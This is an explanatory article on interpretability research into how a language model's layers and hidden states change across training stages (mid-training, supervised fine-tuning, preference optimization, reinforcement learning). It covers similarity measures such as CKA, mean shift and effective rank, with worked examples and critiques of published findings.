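# How a language model's layers change during post-training, and what this shows about learning to reason

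## Layers, training stages and the question of where reasoning is learned

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have different weights, the numbers set by training. A mid-sized open model has around thirty layers. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of general text to produce the base model. Post-training follows in a series of shorter stages that shape how the model answers. Much of a model's skill at writing a long chain of thought, the reasoning text before its final answer, comes from post-training, as does much of its success on mathematics and programming problems that the base model usually gets wrong.

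Post-training changes a model's weights but not their shape, so researchers can save copies along the way (checkpoints), run the same problem through each, and compare what every layer does. They want to know where in the network the gain arises: near the output, in a band in the middle, or a little everywhere. They also still dispute whether the gain is new ability or better use of ability that the base model already had. Finding the layers that changed most may not answer either question, because the new ability need not depend on those layers. For example, a layer could change a great deal because the model now opens its answers differently, while the problem is solved in layers that training barely changed.

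### What a layer does to a token

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it. One comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. If h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, then

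h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP takes as its input the vector to which attention has already added its part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. The vector that it holds for one token at one layer is the token's hidden state. Writing the update out for all layers at once, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does, gives a plain sum: the hidden state at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that every layer so far has added. Layers never replace the vector. They can only add to it, though adding the negative of something cancels it.

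According to the survey, attention mostly moves and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. The equation also omits the rescaling that each layer applies to the vector before using it. Because of this rescaling, a contribution's effect on a later layer depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

After the last layer, the model turns a vector into a prediction. *VISIT* (2023) describes how the last token's hidden state at that layer is normalised and multiplied by a matrix to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a chain of thought of five thousand tokens takes five thousand runs.

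Researchers can examine a model's hidden states in two ways. With the logit lens, they apply the output step to an earlier hidden state to find which token scores highest. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that recovers some fact from the hidden state, such as the sum of two numbers in the prompt.

### What each training stage supplies

The training stages work in much the same way. A program runs the model on some text, computes a loss (a number that is high when the output is bad by the standard of that stage) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The stages differ in the text and the standard. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every training stage of a family of open models in *Olmo 3*, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient case to follow.

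Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Mid-training used the same loss on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to handle long documents. The mid-training data included instructions and reasoning traces. What the team calls the base model comes after all these stages, so a "base" model may already have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study of mid-training in seven models, notes that other researchers have used "mid-training" to mean long-context training, a late phase of higher-quality text, and preparation for reinforcement learning.

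Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the model now learns to reproduce good answers to prompts. When a stronger model wrote those answers, including the reasoning, the procedure is called distillation. Many of the "reasoning models" whose internals researchers study are distilled. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compares six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. Five of the six got their reasoning by distillation, and only one had reinforcement learning as well.

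Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), with r(y) = β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability the current model gives answer y, p₀(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio p(y)/p₀(y) for the preferred answer grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss has no term for whether a particular reasoning step is right or wrong.

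In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the training text itself. It samples answers, an automatic check marks them, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running a program's tests, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. If all of them fail, they all score the same, and the scores give no signal for changing the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a model that wrote malformed search queries. Every attempt failed the format check, and the reward stayed flat until a short SFT run on a few hundred well-formed examples. In the guide's words, RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." Runwal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied RL directly to base models. Most of the models stayed near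 zero on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, whereas the same RL worked well after mid-training.

The order of stages varies. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training when they want a model for checkable reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, has eight post-training stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. The Olmo team also trained a variant called RL-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT, which lets researchers study the effect of RL by itself.

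### Three things called a trajectory

Each hidden state belongs to a layer, a token and a training checkpoint. Researchers hold two of these fixed, vary the third and call the result a trajectory, often without saying which one varies. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) follows one reasoning step up through the layers. Gjølbye and colleagues stay at one layer and follow the model from token to token as it writes. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure change across both layers and tokens, using the distance from each hidden state to the one at the previous token and to the one a layer below. They use "time" to mean the order in which the model writes tokens, not the course of training.

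A small problem shows how different these are: if A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, what is A? A model asked to reason step by step writes that B is 5, then that A is 6. Three groups have studied similar problems, each in a different model.

**Across depth.** A depth profile plots a measure layer by layer at one position in the text, such as the point just before the model writes the 5. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) does this for larger sums in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes could not read the sum in the lowest layers, but their accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and settled near 100% from layer 19. With the logit lens, the correct token did not rank first until somewhere between layers 23 and 31. So the sum was present for several layers in a form that the output step could not yet use. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar order for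 subtraction. Numbers appeared among the intermediate predictions around layer 9 but approached the right result only after layer 34.

**Across checkpoints.** One can also compare the hidden state just before the 5 with the hidden state at the same position in earlier saved versions of the model. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) describes a 12-layer model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on 90,000 worked arithmetic problems in Indonesian. Early on, the model followed the right procedure but got many of the intermediate sums wrong. Between training steps 3,000 and 12,500, a probe became much better at reading the correct digit from the hidden state, mainly in the last layers. During this middle phase of training, the share of problems solved rose from under 10% to about 60%. Because the model is tiny and never had a separate post-training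 phase, the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of what RL does to a large model.

**Across tokens.** Finally, a generation trajectory follows one checkpoint along the text. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems of exactly this form and trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. Before the chain of thought began, the best probe recovered A in only 17.9% of test problems and B in about half. During the chain of thought, the best probe recovered A in at least 97%, but no probe reached 90% until the last equation, shortly before the answer appeared in the text. Changing the hidden states over the chain of thought could change the final answer, while changing those over the problem statement could not.

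The three do not always change together. A model's depth profile might be almost the same before and after post-training, even though the model writes quite different text and so follows a different path from token to token.

### A late difference can have an early cause

Suppose two checkpoints are identical except for the weights of layer 10, which in the second checkpoint adds an extra vector d to some token's residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, d is still part of it at every later layer. Those layers also receive d in their input, so their outputs change even though their weights are the same. A plot of the difference between the checkpoints against depth will show nothing up to layer 9, then a gap that persists and may well grow through the last layer. The largest difference could be at that last layer, twenty layers above the only weights that changed.

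Elhage and colleagues give the general rule that what a layer adds persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, so a difference can also shrink with depth. A difference can also spread to later tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally states that the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions, and that attention heads draw on the states of earlier tokens as well as the current one. An extra vector at one token in layer 10 can therefore reach all the tokens after it from layer 11 onward.

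This limits what the arithmetic results above show about individual layers. Finding the sum with a probe at layer 25 of Llama is little evidence of what layer 25 does, because the sum was already there at layer 19. Lumbantobing and Situngkir saw the clearest improvement in the last layers, but training may have improved the input to those layers. Similarity measures, which score how alike two checkpoints' hidden states are at each layer, have the same limitation. To attribute a change to a particular layer, researchers have to give that layer the same input under both sets of weights and compare what it adds, or swap or remove the layer and see how the model's behavior changes.

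During a single forward pass, each layer can affect only the layers above it, so if two checkpoints already differ at layer 10, we can safely infer that the cause lies in layer 10 or below (the starting vectors included), provided both process the same text.

### Same text, or each model's own

One way to collect hidden states from two checkpoints is to give both the same text. Li and colleagues did this when they followed models through pretraining, feeding each checkpoint sequences from the same collection of web pages. The text can also be a finished chain of thought. In the usual procedure, which *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes, researchers let a model write its answer, then feed the prompt and answer back in as fixed text and record the hidden states in one pass. Any other checkpoint that shares the vocabulary can process the same text.

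The other way is to let each checkpoint write its own answer and record its states over that. The comparison then mixes two changes. For any summary measure M,

M(new weights, new text) − M(old weights, old text) = [M(new weights, new text) − M(old weights, new text)] + [M(old weights, new text) − M(old weights, old text)]

The bracket with the new text in both terms measures the effect of changing the weights, and the bracket with the old weights in both terms measures the effect of changing the text. A study in which each model reads its own text measures only the sum of the two. In such a study, a difference at a low layer also doesn't show that the weights at or below that layer changed. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning tokens as the only information that persists from one generation step to the next. A change confined to the top layer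 can make the model pick a different word, which enters at the bottom layer from the next step on, so even the lowest layers will look different.

Answer length alone can seriously distort comparisons of hidden states. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct the path of hidden states is during generation by dividing the straight-line distance from start to end by the length of the path. Paths looked less direct on harder problems, but harder problems also lead to longer answers, and longer paths are almost automatically less direct. After the researchers statistically controlled for length, the relation reversed, and harder problems went with more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic.

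In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text itself matters by holding the weights fixed and changing the text. They had an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, process reasoning written by the base model, by itself, and by a distilled reasoning model from the same family. At successive points they measured how well a probe could read the correct answer from the last layer. On this measure, at this layer, the results depended more on which model had written the text than on which model was processing it. This is partly unsurprising, because good reasoning text often comes close to stating the answer. Meaningless filler of the same length did not help, so the extra computation cannot explain the effect.

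Using the same text for both models may not always be the best choice. The main difference between a model trained to reason and its predecessor may be in what they write next, which a comparison on fixed text leaves out. Also, reasoning text generated by the trained model will resemble that model's usual output but may be unlike the base model's, and some of the measured difference will come from this mismatch.

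## How similar each layer stays from one checkpoint to the next

Researchers examined which layers fine-tuning changes well before anyone trained models to reason at length. Around 2020 they usually studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer that processes a whole text at once and does not generate new text. Google pretrained it to fill in missing words, and other teams then fine-tuned it for one narrow task at a time.

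In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's layers before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing the grammar of a sentence. They ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and selected 5,000 tokens. At each layer of each model, they measured how similar every token's hidden state was to every other token's, then correlated the original model's similarities with the fine-tuned model's. For sentence pairs and question answering, the fine-tuned models differed from the original mainly in the top layers. For grammar, the difference began around layer 5. The results were consistent with those from tests in which the team froze part of the model during fine-tuning.

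Even the layers that changed kept most of their content. Probes for grammar and meaning usually lost between half a point and two points of accuracy, not much more than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The changes were also smaller on sentences unlike the fine-tuning data. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, similarly found that fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the overall arrangement of the data points.

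SFT has a similar effect on today's much larger models, but RL changes hardly any layer on the most common measure, even in models whose scores rise by 20 points. We need to know what the measures don't capture before we can interpret this result.

### Cosine similarity, mean shift and CKA

Suppose two checkpoints process the same n texts. At one layer, average the hidden states over the tokens of each text, which gives one vector per text: b(i) from the base model and s(i) from the fine-tuned model. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity,

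cosine similarity = average over i of [ b(i) · s(i) / ( |b(i)| × |s(i)| ) ]

which is 1 if every vector still points the same way. It ignores the vectors' lengths. The mean shift is the distance that the centre of the whole set has moved:

mean shift = | average of s(i) − average of b(i) |

It ignores how the vectors lie around that centre.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the arrangement of the texts relative to one another. Put the vectors b(i) in the rows of a matrix B and the vectors s(i) in the rows of a matrix S, and subtract the average row from each matrix. Then

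CKA = ‖SᵀB‖² / ( ‖BᵀB‖ × ‖SᵀS‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each checkpoint, write down the dot product of every pair of centred vectors in an n-by-n table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. A score of 1 means that the tables match, up to an overall scale.

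Four texts and two dimensions are enough to see how this behaves. Let the base model's vectors be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Their average is already zero, and BᵀB has the entries 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now stretch the second axis threefold, so that the last two vectors become (0,3) and (0,−3). SᵀS then has 2 and 18 on its diagonal, SᵀB has 2 and 6, and

CKA = (2² + 6²) / ( √(2² + 2²) × √(2² + 18²) ) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78

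Rotating the four vectors instead changes none of the dot products between them, so CKA stays at exactly 1. Adding the same vector to all four also gives 1, because subtracting the average removes whatever we added. The other two measures respond quite differently to these changes:

| Change to the four vectors | Cosine similarity | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 |
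| Stretch the second axis threefold | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Add (5,0) to every vector | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |

None of the three changes shows up in every column. The cosine in the middle row is 1 partly because these vectors lie on the axes, so stretching doesn't turn them. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* that rotations, reflections and equal scaling in all directions always leave CKA unchanged, while unequal stretching generally lowers it.

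Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, because they may hold the same information in different coordinates. It makes less sense for two checkpoints of one model, because later layers depend on particular directions. Rotating one layer's output without changing the next layer's weights would ruin the model, but CKA at the rotated layer would still be 1. Constant shifts, which CKA also ignores, matter in practice too, since researchers can change a model's behavior by training a single vector and adding it to every token's hidden state at one layer.

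### After supervised fine-tuning, the last layers differ most

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied all three measures to Mistral-7B and to four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the developers published checkpoints that had gone through SFT but not preference training or RL. The base and fine-tuned models processed the same texts, drawn from seven benchmarks and datasets that include school mathematics, programming and encyclopedia articles.

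In the 64-layer 32B model, CKA stays above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift is below 1 for most layers and jumps to more than 12 within the last five. Cosine similarity also drops in the late layers.

A CKA of 0.94 is still high, and some of the late rise in the other measures would occur anyway, because differences from lower layers accumulate in the residual stream. The mean shift is also an absolute distance, so it grows when the vectors get longer. Zhao and colleagues report that the states' largest singular value, which measures how far they extend along their main direction, rises above 500 in the last fifth of the layers in both base and fine-tuned models. Relative to the vectors' length, a shift of 12 in those layers may be no larger than a shift of 1 in the lower layers.

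The drop in CKA also fits the role of the late layers, where the model settles on its next word. When Zhao and colleagues used intermediate hidden states of the 32B model to predict the next token directly, accuracy was under 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose steeply. SFT changes word choice a great deal, if only because the model now answers in the style of its training examples.

Zhao and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that new information overwrites old in the top layers and that forgetting happens mainly there. The similarity scores can't establish this, because a harmless change of style would produce the same scores. They found that each layer's weight change correlates strongly with its loss of cosine similarity (r = −0.79 in the 13B model), but both quantities trend with depth, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across layers. When they swapped or trained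 blocks of layers, the middle of the model was the more useful part, even though its similarity scores had barely changed.

### Mid-training changes a great deal, RL very little

Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models, of 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. They then trained most of these models with RL on checkable problems in mathematics, code and science. They analyzed the weights of Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, and the hidden states of those two models and LLaMA-3.1. All three have about 8 billion parameters. Nemotron-H is a hybrid with only four attention layers among its 52. It moves information between tokens mostly through Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text.

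Dividing the size of each weight matrix's change by the size of the original matrix gives its relative change. In Granite, the overall relative change was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for RL, a ratio of about 580. In Nemotron-H, the ratio was about 370. Mid-training changed over 90% of individual weights by more than 1% of their own value, while RL changed about 5% of them by that much.

If the 5% of weights that count as changed were typical in size and had each moved by at least 1%, the overall change would be at least √0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.002. The measured change is several times smaller, so most of these weights must be unusually small ones, for which 1% is a tiny distance. By this measure, RL made small changes almost everywhere it made any, rather than the large changes in a few important places that Runwal and colleagues' phrase "surgical refinement" might suggest.

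The size of a weight change was a poor guide to what the model had gained. RL moved the weights about as far when it started from the base model as when it started from the mid-trained one, and in much the same types of matrix. Yet without mid-training, Granite scored about 37 points lower on mathematics after RL. The study compared the size and location of the weight changes, which its abstract calls identical, but two changes of equal size can point in different directions. For example, the team mid-trained Granite once with science data in the mix and once without. The two versions moved almost the same distance from the base model (0.175 and 0.177), but the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52. After the same RL on mathematics and code, the version with science data scored 53% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the other scored 36%.

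RL also moved the weights away from their starting point mostly early in training, in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. The share of weights past the 1% threshold grew more gradually, from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at the end. Benchmark scores also rose fastest early on, but many were still rising late in training. This fits with the weight measurements, because weights can keep moving without getting further from where they began. Runwal and colleagues did not track the similarity of hidden states step by step, so they showed this early movement only for the weights.

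To compare hidden states, they ran each checkpoint on 200 texts from each of three sources: Wikipedia, the web collection C4, and the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. They averaged the states over each text and computed CKA at every layer. Between the mid-trained and RL checkpoints, the minimum values in their summary are all at least 0.9993, across every layer, model and source. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the texts changed these minimums by at most 0.0001.

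Mid-training had a far larger effect, and the layer that changed most depended on the model and the text. In Granite it was always the last layer, where CKA was about 0.63 on the mathematics questions and 0.89 on the other two sources. In Nemotron-H, CKA on the mathematics questions fell to about 0.41 at layer 48, then rose to about 0.75 at the last layer. LLaMA changed most on web text, where CKA fell to about 0.71 at layer 29, then rose to about 0.90.

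Runwal and colleagues also had every checkpoint solve 200 problems from MATH500, a standard set of competition-style mathematics questions. None of these problems had been in the RL data. Next to the CKA scores, the results are striking:

| Model | Lowest CKA reported, base vs mid-trained | Lowest CKA, mid-trained vs RL | Problems solved: base → mid-trained → RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% → 75.5% → 79.5% |
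| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.71 | 0.9996 | 2.6% → 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% → 61.6% → 83.0% |

Nemotron-H's hidden states changed more during mid-training than those of the other two models, but it solved fewer problems afterward. It then gained 21 points during RL, with hardly any change in CKA. Across these three models, the amount of change at a stage does not predict the improvement at that stage. Mid-training caused nearly all the measured change, but that is not enough reason to credit it with all of the final ability, even though Granite fits that description fairly well.

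The CKA formula that Runwal and colleagues print omits the subtraction of the average, which could affect these numbers. If their program omitted it too, a large average vector common to both checkpoints would push scores towards 1. In the four-vector example, adding (5,0) to both the original and the stretched vectors and then skipping the subtraction gives 0.99 instead of 0.78. However, CKA stands for centered kernel alignment, and centering means subtracting the average, so the omission may well be only in the write-up.

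### How much SFT changes depends on what came before

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) studied how mid-training affects the SFT that follows. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and gave some of them a mid-training phase in which a fifth of the text was code. They then fine-tuned both kinds on 5,000 Python examples and used CKA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning.

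On programming text, the last layer changed less in the models that had seen code in mid-training. This effect was weaker on web text. After SFT, the models were highly similar by CKA with or without mid-training. But the smallest mid-trained model, whose last layer had changed less, had a loss of 2.50 on unseen Python, compared with 2.66 for its counterpart without mid-training, and it also forgot less about web text.

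These models are tiny by current standards, and they learned to continue Python files, which is quite different from solving problems step by step. Still, the result suggests that some of the late-layer change in SFT is simply adaptation to an unfamiliar kind of text, and that earlier training can do part of this adaptation in advance. This affects how we read the OLMo2 scores. Liu and colleagues list OLMo2 among the model families that use mid-training, so a comparison that starts from its base checkpoints will miss any changes that mid-training had already made.

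### SFT and RL from the same starting point

Zhao and colleagues studied SFT and Runwal and colleagues studied RL, but they used different models and data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods more directly. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT and with RL on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a stronger model wrote the solutions, and the team kept those with correct answers. They trained one version on solutions with long reasoning and another on solutions without it. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

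Their measure of change resembles the mean shift. At each layer, they found the two directions along which the hidden states vary most and took the average position along each. They then averaged these positions over all layers to get one point per model. Drift is the distance between two models' points. Because it averages over layers, it doesn't show how much each layer changed, and movements in opposite directions at different layers can cancel out. The table shows drift from the base model alongside average benchmark scores. "Other tasks" need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions and answering questions in conversation.

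| Model | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other tasks | Score, mathematics | Score, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

On mathematics, RL drifted less than half as far as SFT and reached the highest score. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL keeps the model's general abilities because it leaves the hidden states more stable. But this measure of drift explains little of the difference between the models on other tasks. There, RL and SFT with long reasoning drifted almost equally far, but RL gained 7 points over the base model while SFT lost 25. The SFT version that drifted by far the most also lost less than the one that drifted a third as far.

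RL and SFT differ more clearly in the models' outputs. On mathematics problems, the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the RL model's was 0.08, compared with 0.37 for SFT without long reasoning (identical predictions would give 0). On instruction-following prompts, the figures were 0.02 and 0.28. Part of the difference arises because SFT pulled the model towards another model's wording, whereas RL reinforced text the model had written itself, so we can't tell from this experiment how much comes from rewarding correct answers.

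Chan and colleagues examined the same contrast by testing whether a language model that reasons better is a better starting point for an embedding model. Embedding models, used in systems such as search engines, turn a text into one vector so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Developers often build them by training a language model further on pairs of related texts. Starting from RL-trained models did not help in the four cases tested. Compared with embedding models built in the same way from the checkpoints before RL, scores on three benchmarks differed by between −0.26 and +0.67 points. For comparison, the team included one pair in which the later model had had SFT. The embedding model built from that later model scored 12 points lower on a multilingual benchmark and slightly higher on the other two.

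To explain this, they compared hidden states at several levels of detail. Their main RL example was a distilled 1.5B reasoning model before and after an unusually long RL run, and their SFT example was the distillation that had produced that model. They ran both checkpoints in each pair on the same chains of thought, written by a larger model, and compared individual tokens rather than averages over the text. CKA dropped under SFT and remained high under RL, consistent with the results of Runwal and colleagues. The new comparison makes those results more convincing, since Runwal and colleagues had used only averaged states and no reasoning text.

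Long RL replaced roughly a third of each token's closest neighbours, although the overall arrangement held steady. Further training as an embedding model did not bring the old neighbours back. For every token, Chan and colleagues listed the ten tokens with the most similar hidden states, once for each checkpoint. They then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Averaged over tokens and layers, the result was 0.48 for RL, which corresponds to about six or seven shared neighbours out of ten, and 0.07 for SFT, which corresponds to about one.

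Chan and colleagues suggest that RL may be grouping related reasoning steps together. That is possible, but many tokens have near neighbours at almost equal distances, and a very small disturbance can reorder them. The same overlap between two RL runs that differ only in their random seed would be one useful baseline.

### What a CKA near 1 leaves open

A model can improve by 20 points while its CKA stays at 0.9996 because CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. For example, in the set of vectors (10,0), (−10,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), the second direction accounts for 1% of the variance. Deleting the second coordinate makes the last two vectors identical, so no later layer could process them differently, but CKA between the original and altered sets is still 0.99995.

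A single extreme input can also hide a change. If we add a fifth vector, (20,0), to both sets in the earlier stretching example, CKA rises from 0.78 to 0.999, although the other four vectors are stretched just as much as before.

CKA can also shift substantially in high dimensions with little effect on what a network does, according to two studies cited by Chan and colleagues (Davari and colleagues, 2023; Hayne and colleagues, 2024). Chan and colleagues therefore warn against using it as a proxy for whether two models do the same task in the same way. In the stretching example, if the next layer divides the second coordinate by three before using it, the stretch has no effect on the output, despite the score of 0.78. Chan and colleagues also cite a result by Harvey and colleagues (2025) that CKA reflects how well the best linear readouts of two sets of hidden states agree, averaged over many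 possible readout tasks. This average can be near 1 even if one particular readout, such as the one that determines whether the model checks a step before going on, has changed completely.

Small differences between models also compound over many steps of reasoning. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will solve about 37% of problems. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.5%, it will solve about 61%. The hidden states at any single step might be nearly the same in both models, and comparing them on fixed text would not show the effect.

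A CKA near 1 shows that RL did not rearrange these models' hidden states on a large scale, at any layer, for the kinds of text that the researchers tried. This is evidence against any account in which RL rebuilds the way a model represents mathematics, but RL could still have added a new skill that depends on a few low-variance directions or a constant shift. Chan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that RL finds paths through an existing landscape without redrawing it, but their own nearest-neighbour results show some local changes. Only an intervention on those changes could show whether they matter for reasoning.

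## How many dimensions the representations use

CKA compares two checkpoints. Researchers can also estimate how many directions a single checkpoint's hidden states spread over, and track that number through training. In one study of a model's full post-training, the number rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RL. RL also made the model's answers less varied, but the fall isn't enough to explain what RL does, because the study measured only the last layer and the number can change without any change in what a model can do.

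### Effective rank and spectral decay

A mid-sized model's hidden state might have 4,096 entries, but over a set of texts the states vary far more in some directions than in others. Measuring this starts, as for CKA, with a matrix that has one text's hidden state in each row, with the average row subtracted from every row. Each singular value of this matrix measures how far the states extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and its square is proportional to the variance along that direction. The spectrum is the full list of singular values, from largest to smallest.

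To turn a spectrum into a number of dimensions, Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Two equal shares (0.5, 0.5) have an entropy of 0.69, so the effective rank is exactly 2. Shares of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.33, so the effective rank is about 1.4, because the second direction contributes little. Like CKA, effective rank does not change under rotation or overall scaling.

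Papers differ in which values they convert to shares when computing effective rank. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which used effective rank to judge image models, follows Roy and Vetterli in using the singular values. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe, but they use the variances, which are the squared singular values. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75 under the original definition and 1.38 with squares. The two versions can also disagree about which of two models uses more dimensions. One singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 give an effective rank of 89 under the original definition but 20 with squares, whereas thirty equal values give 30 under both. It is therefore safest to compare effective ranks only within one paper.

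Li and colleagues also measured how fast the spectrum decays, and found that the i-th largest variance is roughly proportional to i^(−α). If α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the top one, and if α = 2, it has a hundredth. A larger α therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank. With four directions, for example, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the effective rank from about 3.5 to 2.4.

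### Up during SFT and DPO, down during RL

Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B, through all three stages of its post-training. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO, and then fell steadily during RL on checkable answers. The decay rate α moved in the opposite direction, as expected.

For DPO they offer a partial explanation. Writing a for r(preferred) and b for r(rejected), we can rewrite the DPO loss as

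−log σ(a − b) = −log [ eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) ]

which is the loss for picking the right item out of two. Image models trained to pick a matching picture out of many non-matching ones also gain effective rank, since they have to learn directions that separate the two kinds. This is an argument by analogy, and the team did not test it on Tülu.

The model's behavior changed as its effective rank fell during RL. Li and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of high-school competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was right. With 16 attempts per problem, the model after 2,400 steps of RL solved more problems than the model from before RL. With 256 attempts, it solved fewer than both the pre-RL model and a checkpoint from partway through RL. RL had apparently made the model's usual solutions more reliable but reduced its chance of finding rare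 ones. The team suggests that a higher effective rank helps a model search, though they describe their findings as "primarily correlational."

For SFT, they link expansion to memorizing the training examples and doing worse on unfamiliar ones. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B from different pretraining checkpoints, and the models that started from later checkpoints fit the fine-tuning data better but did no better on a related dataset. The later checkpoints also had a higher effective rank, but this evidence is indirect because the extra pretraining had changed other things about the model too.

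### One layer, one token per text

These measurements come from the last token of each text at the last layer. Li and colleagues justify using the last layer by showing that intermediate layers go through the same phases during pretraining. They did not repeat the check for post-training, so we can't tell from the Tülu result where in the network the expansion or compression took place.

The last layer is also a special case because the model computes its output directly from it. If RL makes a model favour fewer continuations, the states that encode those preferences may well spread over fewer directions. The fall in effective rank and the loss of variety among answers could then partly reflect the same change, measured just before and just after the output step.

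Other work gives good reason to doubt that one layer can represent all of them. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tülu's base model, the entropy of the spectrum starts high, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32 across the layers. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 28-layer language model on numerical time series lowered the effective rank of early and late layers but raised that of middle layers, so measuring only the last layer would have shown compression.

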